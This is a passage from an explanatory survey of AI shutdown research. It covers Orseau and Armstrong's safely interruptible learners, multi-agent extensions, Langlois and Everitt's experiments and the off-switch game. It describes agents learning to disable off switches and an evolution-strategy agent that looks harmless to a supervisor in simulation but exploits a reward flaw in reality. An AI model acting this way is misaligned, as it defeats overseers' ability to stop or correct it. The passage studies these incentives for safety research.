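Sarsa also converges when people interrupt it. Orseau and Armstrong show that its expected update, like Q-learning's, shrinks errors by the factor γ, apart from a disturbance that vanishes as exploration fades. But Sarsa's target averages over the next actions the agent actually takes. In a state where operators always try to interrupt, a share θ of these actions comes from the interruption policy and 1 − θ from the agent's own choice. Sarsa's estimates therefore converge to accurate values for the interrupted task.

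This and the two-state example together imply Theorem 15, that Sarsa is not safely interruptible even in the weak sense. Sarsa's estimates converge to the values in the table above, and the agent, acting on them, settles in s1 with a gap of 0.2. One counterexample is enough because the definition requires the gap to close for every way of interrupting the agent.

Under the theorem, Sarsa can still learn the best action if interruptions don't change which action looks best. If sorting boxes earned a reward of 0.4 instead of 0.6, a trip outside would be worth more even with interruptions, at 0.5, and a robot trained with Sarsa would go out.

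Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa by changing one term. Their Safe Sarsa uses this rule:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α)·Q(s, a) + α·[r + γ·Q(s′, a′)], with *a′* drawn from the agent's own policy

Safe Sarsa differs from ordinary Sarsa only in that *a′* need not be the action the agent takes. When an interruption in s2 forces the agent to take *b*, Safe Sarsa still draws *a′* from its own policy. This draw is usually *a*, which gives the target 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.

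By Theorem 17, this is enough to make Sarsa safely interruptible in the strong sense, under the same conditions as for Q-learning. The expected update no longer depends on θ and is now identical to that of an uninterrupted Sarsa agent. Such an agent is known to converge to the optimal values if it explores forever and its probability of acting randomly falls to zero. Interruptions still affect how often Safe Sarsa visits each state, but not the values it converges to.

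Safe Sarsa differs from Q-learning in that its target still includes the agent's own random exploration. During training it should therefore keep away from a cliff, as ordinary Sarsa does, without avoiding places where people interrupt it. This could be useful for a physical robot.

### An agent for every computable world

Q-learning and Sarsa need a finite environment in which no mistake is permanent. Orseau and Armstrong then studied idealized agents that can learn any environment a computer program could generate, to see whether safe interruptibility was possible under much weaker assumptions.

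The best known of these is AIXI, designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which considers all computable environments at once and plans using their probabilities. It was unsuitable because it can stop exploring too early and never find the best policy. Orseau and Armstrong instead used an agent from Lattimore and Hutter's *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. This agent has a list of all deterministic computable environments, meaning those in which the agent's actions fully determine what happens. It follows the best policy for the first environment on the list that fits everything it has observed. Occasionally, it also explores with a burst of random actions.

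In the original design, a burst begins at time t with probability 1/t and lasts for log t steps. That design would have required θ = 1 − 1/log(log t), which approaches 1 at a rate Orseau and Armstrong considered unsatisfyingly slow. After a million steps, the override would work only 62 percent of the time. They raised the probability of starting a burst to about 1/(2√t), which allows θ = 1 − 1/log(t + 1), or about 93 percent after a million steps. The agent then starts about a thousand bursts in its first million steps, compared with about fourteen in the original design. They also stopped the agent from changing its policy between bursts, to simplify the proof.

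Theorem 18 states that this agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense. The proof has four steps:

1. The true environment is somewhere on the list, and no observation can ever rule it out. The agent can only move down the list, and can never move past the true environment, so at some point it settles on one entry for good.
2. That entry may be the wrong one. Suppose the best policy for it falls short of the true optimum by some fixed amount, and keeps doing so in a share of time steps that doesn't shrink to zero. Then at each of those steps there is a sequence of actions, of some fixed length, that would expose the entry as wrong.
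3. The bursts eventually become longer than that sequence. Infinitely many of them escape interruption from start to finish, and in some of those the random actions happen to match the sequence. The agent would then have discarded the entry, which contradicts the first step.
4. The policy the agent settles on is therefore good enough on average. Bursts take up a shrinking share of the agent's time, so the agent follows this policy almost always.

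The third step can take an extremely long time. Suppose the agent has two possible actions and needs a particular sequence of ten. A random burst begins with that sequence one time in 1,024. If operators try to interrupt every step, the agent's chance of completing ten uninterrupted steps around time one million is about 4 in a trillion. The proof requires only that the chances sum to infinity over all time.

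The agent meets only the weak requirement because it never stops exploring. It gives up reward whenever a burst of exploration begins, so the gap keeps reopening. Lattimore and Hutter had proved that no policy can meet the strong requirement in this class of environments if the discount is computable. In one part of their argument, the action *up* always pays 1/2 and *down* pays nothing. With a discount of 0.9, always choosing *up* is worth 5, and three *downs* in a row cost 1.355. A policy that meets the strong requirement must therefore at some point stop choosing *down* three times in a row. A second environment is identical up to that point, but three later *downs* in a row unlock a reward of 1 for every further *down*. Unlocking it is worth 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, but the policy will never try, since its observations are the same in both environments.

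Nobody can build the agent of Theorem 18, because no program can search through its list. Lattimore and Hutter also showed that no ordinary deterministic program can meet even the weak requirement in this class. For any such program, one can construct an environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the program would choose.

Orseau and Armstrong still presented the theorem as a counterexample to the concern, which they attributed to Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown. Their agent doesn't include its own interruptions in its plans, because the override is part of the agent and does not appear in any of the environments on its list.

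### What the theorems leave open

Orseau and Armstrong were unsure whether all learning algorithms can easily be made safely interruptible, and gave policy search as an example. A policy-search algorithm adjusts the policy directly, making actions more likely if high rewards followed them. Those rewards include any received during an interruption, so the algorithm has the same difficulty as Sarsa, and many versions have no separate table entry in which to correct it. *AI Safety Gridworlds* states, citing Orseau and Armstrong, that policy-gradient methods, a common form of policy search, are not safely interruptible but can sometimes be made so with a simple modification, although Orseau and Armstrong's proof covers only Sarsa.

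Orseau and Armstrong also asked whether θ could approach 1 faster without losing the guarantee. The schedules above are sufficient, but they did not show that these are the fastest possible. The schedules assume a worst case in which operators may try to interrupt the agent at every opportunity.

Orseau and Armstrong's other open problem was interruptions that the agent knows about in advance, such as an hour-long shutdown at 2 a.m. every night. The warehouse robot shouldn't resist this shutdown, but it also shouldn't be halfway across the yard with a box when it happens. An agent that acts as though nobody will interrupt it again cannot prepare for an interruption, so they thought this problem might need a completely different solution. I think this is the most serious of the three gaps because many ordinary shutdowns, such as those for maintenance or updates, are planned.

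Åslund and colleagues questioned a different assumption, that operators can interrupt the agent in any state. They describe an environment where interruption is possible in only one state, and an attacker makes a dangerous state look like that one. An agent that has stopped exploring takes its usual action in the dangerous state and gets stuck, and nobody can interrupt it. It would have some chance of escaping if it still sometimes acted at random. Theorem 14 requires random exploration to fade away, so designers who expect this kind of attack have to give up some of the guarantee of optimal behavior to make the agent more resilient.

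### Several learners at once

In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi and colleagues showed that the guarantee for one learner doesn't carry over to a group. They imagine two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Each car gets a reward for arriving quickly and a penalty for getting too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars down, but he doesn't dare to brake when Bob's car is right behind him. Bob's car therefore learns to tailgate, accepting a small penalty in return for a faster trip. Adam can still take control at any time, but he will be afraid to brake even when there is snow on the road and he needs to.

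Bob never interrupts his own car, so a safely interruptible algorithm in that car has no forced actions to ignore. The algorithm treats Adam's braking as part of the traffic. Q-learning's update removes the effect of an agent's own forced next action, but it cannot remove the effect of another agent's forced action.

El Mhamdi and colleagues also had to change the definition. The original one compares an agent with the optimal policy, but when several agents are learning, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, and most algorithms have no guarantee of ever reaching an optimum. Their replacement, *dynamic safe interruptibility*, has two requirements:

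- There is some sequence θ tending to 1 under which the agents still try every action in every state infinitely often.
- Given the agents' current tables, the current state and the action taken, the probabilities for the next version of each table do not depend on θ.

The second requirement makes each learning step the same as it would be without interruptions. This is weaker than the original definition because it doesn't guarantee that the agents will learn to act well. Interruptions can still make some states more common than others. El Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge that if the agents could settle into several stable patterns of behavior, this may tip them toward one of them.

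Whether a group meets the new definition depends on what the agents can observe. *Joint action learners* see what every agent does and keep a separate table entry for each combination of actions. They meet the definition if they explore enough and use an update rule that doesn't depend on θ, such as Q-learning's or Safe Sarsa's. The reason is the same as for a single agent. Bob's car records that Adam's car braked, and the consequences of braking are the same whether Adam or his car's software decided to brake. The drawback is that the table can become very large. With ten agents and five actions each, it needs nearly ten million entries for every state.

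*Independent learners* record only their own actions, and El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that they fail. In their counterexample, two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both receive a reward of 1 if their choices match. Interruptions force agent A to play 0 and agent B to play 1. Suppose B currently prefers 0 and acts at random one time in five. If nobody interrupts it, B plays 0 with probability 0.9, so A earns 0.9 on average by playing 0. With θ at 0.9, B plays 0 only 9 percent of the time, and A learns that playing 0 is nearly worthless. (The published proof uses the case where B prefers 1, but there too A's learning depends on θ.)

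The remedy is to send every agent a signal at the end of each step that indicates whether an interruption took effect anywhere in the group. The agents then discard the interrupted steps. In the matching game, this leaves only the steps on which B was free to choose, so A again sees B play 0 with probability 0.9. El Mhamdi and colleagues proved that independent learners with this signal, a suitable update rule and enough exploration meet the new definition.

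Deleting interrupted steps works here because, before an action has any outcome, chance decides whether an interruption takes effect, and the agents delete only the interrupted step. For any given state and combination of actions, the remaining data are therefore a fair sample of the outcomes. The remedy would fail if people waited to see an action's result before deciding whether to interrupt it. *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* gives an example of this, in which operators interrupted the agent only after an action had turned out badly.

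Discarding steps also removes a lot of data. In the matching game, if θ is 0.9 and operators try to interrupt both agents at every step, only one step in a hundred is kept. With ten agents, it would be one in ten billion.

For the same reason, θ has to approach 1 more slowly as the group grows. El Mhamdi and colleagues set θ = 1 − c′/ᵐ√n for m agents, with ε falling at the same rate. This appears to be a slip, because their bound then falls as 1/n², which is too fast to guarantee endless exploration. Replacing the m-th root with the 2m-th root fixes it and gives Orseau and Armstrong's schedule for a single agent. With ten agents and c′ = 1, the override would work only about half the time after a million visits to a state. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that their schedules cover an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, and that practical systems could probably use faster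 ones.

Like Theorems 14 and 17, these guarantees for groups apply to algorithms that store their estimates in a table. Large systems usually replace the table with a neural network, where changing the estimate for one state also changes others. El Mhamdi and colleagues warn that such a network may fit too closely to the states that interruptions push the agents into. They suggest training it more often on experiences from periods when nobody had interrupted the agents for a long time, but they did not test this.

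## Ignoring interruptions and not resisting shutdown

In the introduction to *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers wrote a correct reward function, and ask how to keep human interventions from biasing what the agent learns. They call this problem "related but different" from two older ones, writing good reward functions and keeping a robot from doing damage while it learns. They then make a much larger claim, offering Theorem 18 as a counterexample to the fear that a superintelligent agent may resist shutdown. They write that their ideal agent can be made safely interruptible "and thus" will not try to stop an operator from repeatedly overriding it.

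The proofs show that the agent ignores interruptions in its estimates. The larger claim, that it will leave its switch alone, is introduced with "thus" but not proved.

### One piece of corrigibility, or a big red button

MIRI, where Armstrong was a research associate, welcomed the work as a "new angle of attack" on corrigibility but described interruptibility as an attempt to formalize only "one piece" of it. In the same announcement, MIRI explained that corrigibility matters mainly for systems whose final goals are wrong, because such a system might defend its goals against correction. Orseau and Armstrong had assumed that this situation would not arise. While their paper was under review, Armstrong (2016) made a similar distinction in *Corrigibility and interruptibility for various agents*, describing corrigibility as safe change of an agent's values and interruptibility as safe change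 of its policy.

Press coverage was less careful. Newsweek wrote that the methods "could one day save the world" and described them as a way to keep advanced machines from ignoring turn-off commands. But the override itself guarantees that the agent obeys, and the theorems are about what the agent learns from being overridden. Business Insider was more accurate, reporting that the researchers wanted to keep agents from learning to prevent people from taking control. The phrase "big red button" was already in Orseau and Armstrong's abstract, but El Mhamdi and colleagues called the description misleading because installing a kill switch is technically easy and the hard part is training an agent that doesn't learn to avoid it. In The Week's *This is how scientists are working to prevent a robot rebellion*, Orseau said that no system would ever be foolproof and that this was one of the first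 steps.

The word "interruptibility" has since taken on a wider meaning. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites Orseau and Armstrong when it calls for standard mechanisms that let authorised overseers stop an agent's actions or shut it down entirely. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines interruptibility as operators' ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and adds that the agent must be unable to tamper with the mechanisms for doing so. It advises developers to build these mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning loop. They would have to work regardless of what the agent had learned. The 2016 theorems don't guarantee that an agent won't tamper with such mechanisms, so they can't support this wider meaning.

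### A button on the way to the coffee

Spelled out, the argument behind "thus" seems to be this:

1. The learner comes to value every action as though nobody will interrupt it again.
2. The benefit of disabling the switch is that it prevents interruptions, and the learner values that benefit at zero.
3. So the learner has no reason to disable the switch.
4. So the learner will not disable it.

The coffee robot from the introduction shows where this argument holds and where it fails. Its delivery takes three steps, with a reward of 1 at the end and a discount factor of 0.9, and people stop it in the corridor on half its trips. The planning robot's model included these facts. Its expected discounted reward was 0.405 if it left the switch alone and 0.729 if it first used a step to disable it, so it disabled the switch.

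Now suppose the robot is a Q-learner, and people can stop it with an override that makes it turn back. The robot's state includes whether the override works, and the initiation function returns 0 once the robot has disabled the override. Continuing from the corridor is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so entering the corridor is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, however often people turn the robot back. Disabling the override first takes an extra step, so it is worth only 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729.

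Two small changes to the building alter the result. Suppose the robot can reach the corridor by two equally short routes, and a floor tile on one of them disables the override. Then suppose a piece of litter lies on that tile and the robot earns 0.01 for picking it up.

| Effect of disabling the switch | Value of leaving it alone | Value of disabling it | What the Q-learner does |
|---|---|---|---|
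| Costs one step | 0.81 | 0.729 | Leaves it alone |
| Costs nothing | 0.81 | 0.81 | Either |
| Brings a reward of 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 | Disables it |

The argument works when disabling the switch takes an extra step. In that case the Q-learner does differ from the planner, because it will not use a step to avoid interruptions.

When disabling interruptions loses the robot no reward, it has no preference between disabling them and leaving them alone. Its choice may depend on leftover noise in its estimates or on the order in which the program lists the actions. A robot that crossed the tile on every trip would still be safely interruptible, because its policy is as good as the best one, so the gap in the definition is 0.

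The litter makes things worse, because safe interruptibility now *requires* the robot to disable its switch. A robot that kept off the tile would fall short of the best policy by 0.01 at the start of every trip, so the gap would never close and the robot would not meet the definition.

So the argument doesn't show that the learner will leave the switch alone. The learner has no motive to disable the switch to avoid interruptions, but it may have other motives for disabling it, and it has no motive to keep the switch that could outweigh them. Like the warehouse robot with the broken receiver, it won't try to keep the override working. Warning somebody that a cleaner is about to unplug the receiver would take a step and lower the trip's value from 0.81 to 0.729. Yudkowsky similarly argues that a sufficiently advanced AI that knew about its interruptibility code would have no reason to want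 that code to keep existing.

The risk that an agent will disable its off switch as a side effect of something slightly useful depends on what the agent can do. A robot with four moves on a small grid will seldom disable the switch while collecting litter, but an agent that can edit files, reroute power and choose its own hardware has many more ways to disable it.

### Where the guarantee runs out

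The example so far assumes that the learner values actions as though nobody will interrupt it. This assumption also holds only under certain conditions.

The interruption has to work by changing the agent's choice of action. In the off-switch environment of *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a robot must pass through a cell where, half the time, the interruption holds it in place until the episode ends. The robot gets a reward of −1 for each step and 50 for reaching the goal, and an episode lasts at most 100 steps. A button elsewhere on the grid disables the interruption, but pressing it requires a longer path. Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and the route by the button takes 15. The direct route earns 40 in half of the episodes and −100 in the rest, an average of −30, while the button route always earns 35. A Q-learner that records only its intended moves finds that moving forward often fails,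 so it learns to press the button. *AI Safety Gridworlds* scores the robot only on uninterrupted episodes, where the direct route is the right one because it earns 40 rather than 35.

Orseau and Armstrong wanted agents to be interruptible only in the ways their designers specify, not by anyone at any time. Those ways may not include cutting the power, blocking the door or picking up the robot. In an emergency, people are likely to use whichever method is quickest.

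Permanent shutdown does not fit the theorems either. If operators switch a robot off every evening and on again in the morning, the shutdown is a temporary interruption. But a robot that stays off can't try every action in every state infinitely often, as the proof for Q-learning requires. The override also takes effect independently at each step, which makes a lasting stop unlikely. With θ, the probability that it takes effect, fixed at 0.99, the chance that a robot stays off for a thousand steps is about 1 in 23,000. θ may rise toward 1, but only slowly enough that the override still fails infinitely often.

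Designers might instead freeze the learning algorithm whenever somebody presses the button, so that the agent never records the lost reward. *Enter the Matrix* points out that this doesn't help if the press also ends the trial. The agent still collects less reward in that trial, so actions that prolong trials, such as disabling the switch, still earn more reward. Hiding the button from the agent's sensors may also fail, because the agent can infer from other observations that the button exists.

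A learner that has never been permanently shut down has no data about it and so has not learned to avoid it. A planner can be averse to shutdown without such data because, as Arbital notes, it can infer that being switched off would leave its goals unfulfilled. Yudkowsky objects that interruptibility changes only what happens *after* an interruption, so it cannot help with an AI that foresees one. He sees the 2016 result as addressing systems that repeat what worked last time.

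That description doesn't fit Theorem 18, whose agent does plan. Its plans leave out the override, so it could know exactly how the override's receiver is wired and still treat the receiver as an ordinary object. But a power cord is part of the environment the agent plans for. Once the agent had learned from the evidence that pulling the cord ends all reward, its best policy would include guarding the cord.

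Theorem 18 is therefore a counterexample to the claim that every sufficiently capable agent will resist every kind of interruption. Omohundro's argument does not depend on that claim. He held that agents tend to resist unless somebody counteracts the tendency, and his example was a chess robot that a person was ready to unplug.

The assumption that the reward function is correct causes a different problem. Suppose the designers of the warehouse robot reward it for each box and forget about the people in the yard. Operators try to override it every time it takes a short cut through the crowd. The Q-learner still values the short cut as if it were never interrupted, and attempts it on every trip. If θ follows the schedule 1 − 1/√n, the override fails about 199 times in the first 10,000 attempts. Ordinary Sarsa, which doesn't meet the definition of safe interruptibility, might well learn to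 keep out of the yard. When the reward is wrong, interruptions provide information about what people want, but a safely interruptible learner is designed to ignore it.

Finally, the guarantee holds only in the limit, and the robot has to explore to get there. If the coffee robot starts each trip by choosing between the corridor and a button that disables the override, the theorem requires it to try both infinitely often. If its exploration rate falls as 1/√n, it presses the button at random about a hundred times in its first 10,000 trips. The theorem also requires that the robot can get back from every state, so it does not cover a robot that can permanently cut the wire.

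The ideal agent has the same difficulty. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, cite a proof that any agent guaranteed to become optimal in general environments must eventually try every possible sequence of actions, including those that destroy it. They give up that kind of optimality and design an agent that leaves exploration to trusted mentors and hands over control whenever its predicted reward falls below a threshold. They can prove only that this agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor.

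### Agents whose actions somebody modifies

Langlois and Everitt asked which learning algorithms ignore an override and which work around it. Their model, the *modified-action Markov decision process*, adds one function to the ordinary kind:

P_A(a | π, s) = the probability that the agent executes action *a* in state *s*, given its policy π

In an ordinary process, this is the probability that π assigns to *a*. Orseau and Armstrong's override mixes π with the interruption policy. Because the function takes the whole policy as input, it can also describe a supervisor who examines how the agent would behave in other situations, or inspects its neural network, before letting it proceed.

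Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways an algorithm might get around such a function. An algorithm with an *adversarial state incentive* favours policies that lead to states with less interference, for example by hiding from oversight or disabling an off switch. An algorithm with an *adversarial policy incentive* favours policies that do not trigger the interference in the first place, such as one that falsely looks harmless on inspection.

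What an algorithm does depends on the equation it solves:

- Q-learning looks for values that satisfy an equation in which P_A doesn't appear. It has neither incentive.
- *Virtual Sarsa* draws the next action in its update from the agent's own policy, as Safe Sarsa does. It has neither incentive.
- *Empirical Sarsa*, the ordinary kind, uses the next action actually executed. It takes account of interference at later steps but not at the current one, so it has only the state incentive.
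- Evolution strategies try out many variants of a policy and keep those that earn the most. They use nothing but the total reward, which the interference affects, and they have both incentives.

Virtual Sarsa ignores the modifications even though it is on-policy, which contradicts the usual explanation that off-policy learning makes the difference. The analysis also extends Orseau and Armstrong's result for Q-learning to arbitrary modifications, provided the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often. No general exploration rule can guarantee this, because a modification may block an action altogether.

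They tested the four algorithms on a task with a supervisor. The agent chooses between working in a simulation and working in reality, and one time in ten it gets the opposite of what it chose. In the simulation, the reward is 0 for completing the task honestly and 1 for exploiting a flaw in the reward. In reality, the rewards are 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, the supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which gives a reward of −3. An agent that always chose reality and worked honestly would average 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8.

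Langlois and Everitt also used the off-switch grid and another grid from the same collection, in which a robot can drink whisky on its way to the goal. The whisky gives a small reward but then makes the robot move erratically, so the robot does better to avoid it. The averages in the table below follow from the rewards above, and the other columns show what the trained agents did.

| Algorithm | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average reward | Disables off switch | Drinks whisky |
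|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Exploits | −2.6 | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Exploits | 0.6 | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 | Yes | No |

On the supervised task, each algorithm's final policy was the same in all 100 training runs. The evolution strategy earned the most by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt compare this to Bostrom's "treacherous turn", in which an AI cooperates until it is safe to stop. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned the least because the supervisor caught them every time. Langlois and Everitt consider these two arguably the best agents of the four, since they make the flaw in the reward obvious. This is a fair reply to part of the worry about wrong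 reward functions, because a learner that ignores correction keeps repeating its mistake where the supervisor can see it.

Both algorithms that left the off switch alone also drank the whisky, and for the same reason. They disregard anything that changes their actions, whether it is a supervisor or self-inflicted damage. Designers can separate the two cases by recording the moves the drunken robot intended instead of the ones it made. Q-learning then treats the stumbling as part of the environment and learns to avoid it. However, designers have to know in advance which kinds of interference the robot should ignore and which it should avoid, and the method doesn't work for a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

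Virtual Sarsa's good behavior on the off-switch grid was also less steady than the table suggests. Near the end of training, its average probability of disabling the switch rose again, and individual runs alternated between strategies. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to their fixed learning rate, since the convergence theorems require one that shrinks.

### What the theorem is good for

The 2016 result is still not trivial, because a learner with no concept of a switch can acquire a habit of avoiding it, as Empirical Sarsa did on the grid. Orseau and Armstrong showed how to remove that source of resistance. Langlois and Everitt draw the broader lesson that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce agents that maximize reward, though people sometimes assume it does. The instrumental argument for resisting shutdown starts from an agent that takes whichever action best serves its goal.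 Q-learning doesn't produce such an agent when the executed action can differ from the chosen one, and designers can choose Q-learning for that reason.

A safely interruptible learner also doesn't need to know what people value or why they interrupted it. This suits routine, temporary interventions during training. Orseau and Armstrong suggest using interruptions to take control of a misbehaving robot, move a robot out of a delicate situation, or borrow one for a task it would normally get no reward for.

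Hadfield-Menell and colleagues called Orseau and Armstrong's result complementary to their own. They worked out when an agent's best policy lets a person turn it off, while Orseau and Armstrong worked out when an agent can still learn its best policy despite being turned off. If the best policy crosses the tile that disables the switch, a safely interruptible learner will eventually find that policy, however often people interrupt it.

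## The off-switch game: why an uncertain robot would defer

A safely interruptible robot will give up its off switch for a piece of litter, because it places no value on a working switch. In a paper posted in 2016 and published in 2017, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell proposed a robot that would value the switch. This robot works for a person's benefit but is unsure what would benefit her. If she reaches for the switch, the robot has evidence that it was about to make a mistake.

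Hadfield-Menell's slides for *The Off Switch*, an early talk on this work, explain why the researchers gave up on fixed reward functions. Under almost any such function, the robot either resists shutdown or seeks it, as in Soares and colleagues' button model. A person installs an off switch because she doesn't yet know whether she will want the robot to stop or carry on, but with a fixed reward function, she has to decide in advance.

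### One payoff for two players

The off-switch game is a small case of a more general model. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a machine watches somebody act and infers which reward function that person is pursuing. This isn't enough to make a machine helpful, since a robot that watches someone make her morning coffee should not start trying to get coffee for itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turns the idea into a game between a human and a robot, in which both receive the human's reward at every step. The human knows the reward function, while the robot starts with only a probability for each possible one and learns more by watching her.

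The human and the robot share the same payoff, so the human gains by teaching and the robot gains by learning, although neither is instructed to do so. Suppose a robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each for a person, but doesn't know which she prefers. She can show it which to mass-produce by first making two paperclips herself.

Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* summarizes this approach in three principles. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it is initially uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior. The off-switch game applies these principles to a single decision.

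### Three options and a veto

The robot is considering an action, such as booking a hotel. Let U be the action's utility to the human, where shutdown has utility 0. She is better off with the action when U is positive and with shutdown when U is negative. She knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U.

The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the off switch.
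- It can defer, which means telling her what it proposes to do and waiting.
- It can switch itself off.

If the robot defers, the human either switches it off or lets it go ahead, and it then does what it proposed. Each cell of the payoff table needs only one number, because both players receive it:

| Robot's choice | Human would switch it off | Human would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Defer | 0 | U |
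| Act | U | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

The game lets the robot choose whether the human has a say. In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI risk research, Hadfield-Menell said that the purpose was to measure a system's incentive to bypass oversight, and that this requires an option with no oversight. That option stands for anything a capable machine might do to keep people from switching it off.

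The game also assumes that the human cannot write down her utility function correctly, since otherwise she could give it to the robot, but that she chooses at least roughly in line with it. The robot's goal is assumed to be maximizing her utility. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take this goal as given "by design", so the game doesn't explain how engineers would build it in.

The robot can be uncertain about U even if it knows her tastes. It could know exactly what she likes in a hotel and still not know that her meeting has been cancelled. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention such missing facts as a reason to keep an off switch even on a robot that knows her utility function perfectly.

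### The incentive to defer

Let π(U) be the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead when the action is worth U to her. (In this game, π describes the human's policy, not the robot's.) Deferring is worth E[π(U)·U] on average, since the cases where she switches the robot off add 0. The robot's best alternative is to act, which is worth E[U], or to switch itself off, which is worth 0. The incentive to defer, Δ, is the difference:

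Δ = E[π(U)·U] − max{E[U], 0}

Subtracting the two alternatives separately gives a more useful form:

Δ = min{ E[−U·(1 − π(U))], E[U·π(U)] }

The first expression in the braces is the advantage of deferring over acting. It equals the harm the human prevents by stopping bad actions, minus the benefit she loses by stopping good ones. The second is the advantage of deferring over switching off, which is the average value of what she lets through. Deferring has to beat both alternatives, so the smaller advantage determines whether the robot defers.

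Theorem 1 is about a perfectly rational human, who lets the robot go ahead if U is at least 0 and otherwise switches it off. The proof considers good and bad actions in turn:

1. If U is 0 or more, she lets the robot go ahead, so π(U) = 1. This case adds nothing to the first expression and adds U, which is not negative, to the second.
2. If U is below 0, she switches the robot off, so π(U) = 0. This case adds −U, which is positive, to the first expression and nothing to the second.
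3. Both expressions are therefore averages of numbers that are never negative. So Δ ≥ 0, and deferring is never worse than the best alternative.
4. If the robot gives some probability to U being positive and some to its being negative, both expressions are above 0. So Δ > 0, and deferring is strictly better than either alternative.

The last step requires the robot to be unsure whether the action is good or bad, not just how good it is. For example, a robot that knows a hotel is worth between 20 and 60 to its user is uncertain about U, but her veto could never improve the outcome, so Δ is 0.

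### Rob and the hotel

Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) illustrates the theorem with a robot deciding whether to book an expensive hotel. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells the story with an AI assistant called Rob and a user called Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth between −40 and 60 to Alice, with every value in that range equally likely.

Booking the hotel outright is worth the midpoint of the range, 10, and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks Alice, she approves the booking when it has positive value to her. The chance of this is 60 percent, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. In the other 40 percent of cases she rejects it, which gives 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, and Δ is 18 − 10 = 8. The other formula gives the same answer, because the bookings that Alice rejects would have been worth −20 to her on average, and 0.4 × 20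 = 8.

Δ is also the most that Rob would give up to keep Alice's veto. If the connection to her broke down, Rob would have reason to accept a loss of up to 8 to repair it. Neither a utility-indifferent agent nor a safely interruptible one has this positive incentive.

Rob has no reason to switch itself off either. Suppose the range is −60 to 40, so the booking is probably a bad idea. Booking is worth −10 and doing nothing is worth 0, but asking is worth 0.4 × 20 = 8, because Alice will approve the hotel if it suits her. Δ is again 8, because any two beliefs that are mirror images of each other around 0 give the same Δ.

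The incentive can become very small, though. In another of Neth's examples, the range is −10 to 90, so Rob is 90 percent sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still defers despite its high confidence, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues emphasize, but Δ is only 0.5, so a slight inconvenience in asking would outweigh it. Their analysis of a robot with a normally distributed belief found the same pattern. Δ grows as the belief becomes more spread out and shrinks as its average moves away from 0 in either direction.

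### Free information never hurts

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the theorem to a classic result in decision theory, as does Russell (2017) in a slide. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has negative expected value. Someone who maximizes expected utility and is certain to update correctly on what she learns can't expect to do worse by learning something before she decides.

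The reason is that she can always ignore what she has learned and choose as she would have done anyway. If she changes her mind, it is because the new evidence makes another option look better. In symbols, where E is a possible piece of evidence, p(E) is its probability and f is one of her options:

Σ p(E) × max over f of (expected utility of f, given E) ≥ max over f of (expected utility of f)

In the hotel example, the evidence is Alice's answer. Without it, Rob chooses between an expected value of 10 for booking and 0 for doing nothing. If she says yes, booking is worth 30, and if she says no, it is worth −20. Doing nothing is worth 0 in either case. Taking the better option each time gives an expected value of 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 0 = 18, which is the value of deferring.

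Good's theorem shows that Rob should listen to Alice, while the off-switch game is about whether he should let her decide. If Alice is rational, both lead to the same action, because Rob would choose what she chose after hearing her answer. They can lead to different actions if she can make mistakes. Neth also calls the analogy imperfect because Rob might mishear her.

The comparison also explains why the standard theory of planning did not account for this incentive. An agent in an ordinary Markov decision process can ignore uncertainty about its reward function and act as if the average reward were certain. Rob would treat the range from −40 to 60 as 10 and book the hotel. This works only if the agent can't learn more about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an off switch breaks this condition, because the robot learns something about the reward when the human presses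 it.

### A switch that works at random

The argument depends on why the robot is switched off. Suppose a lottery replaces Alice and approves the booking with probability p, regardless of what it is worth to her. Deferring is then worth p × E[U], which lies between 0, the value of switching off, and E[U], the value of booking without asking. So deferring is never better than the best alternative.

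With p at 0.6, deferring to the lottery is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, while booking outright is worth 10. Rob would lose 4 by deferring, so it has reason to bypass the lottery. Alice also approves 60 percent of the time, but she rejects the bad hotels, while the lottery rejects good and bad ones alike. Rob has the same reason to guard against lightning, which also strikes whether or not the booking is good. In this model, Rob can therefore treat a shutdown by Alice differently from a shutdown by chance, whereas a robot with a fixed goal would treat them alike because both stop it from reaching the goal.

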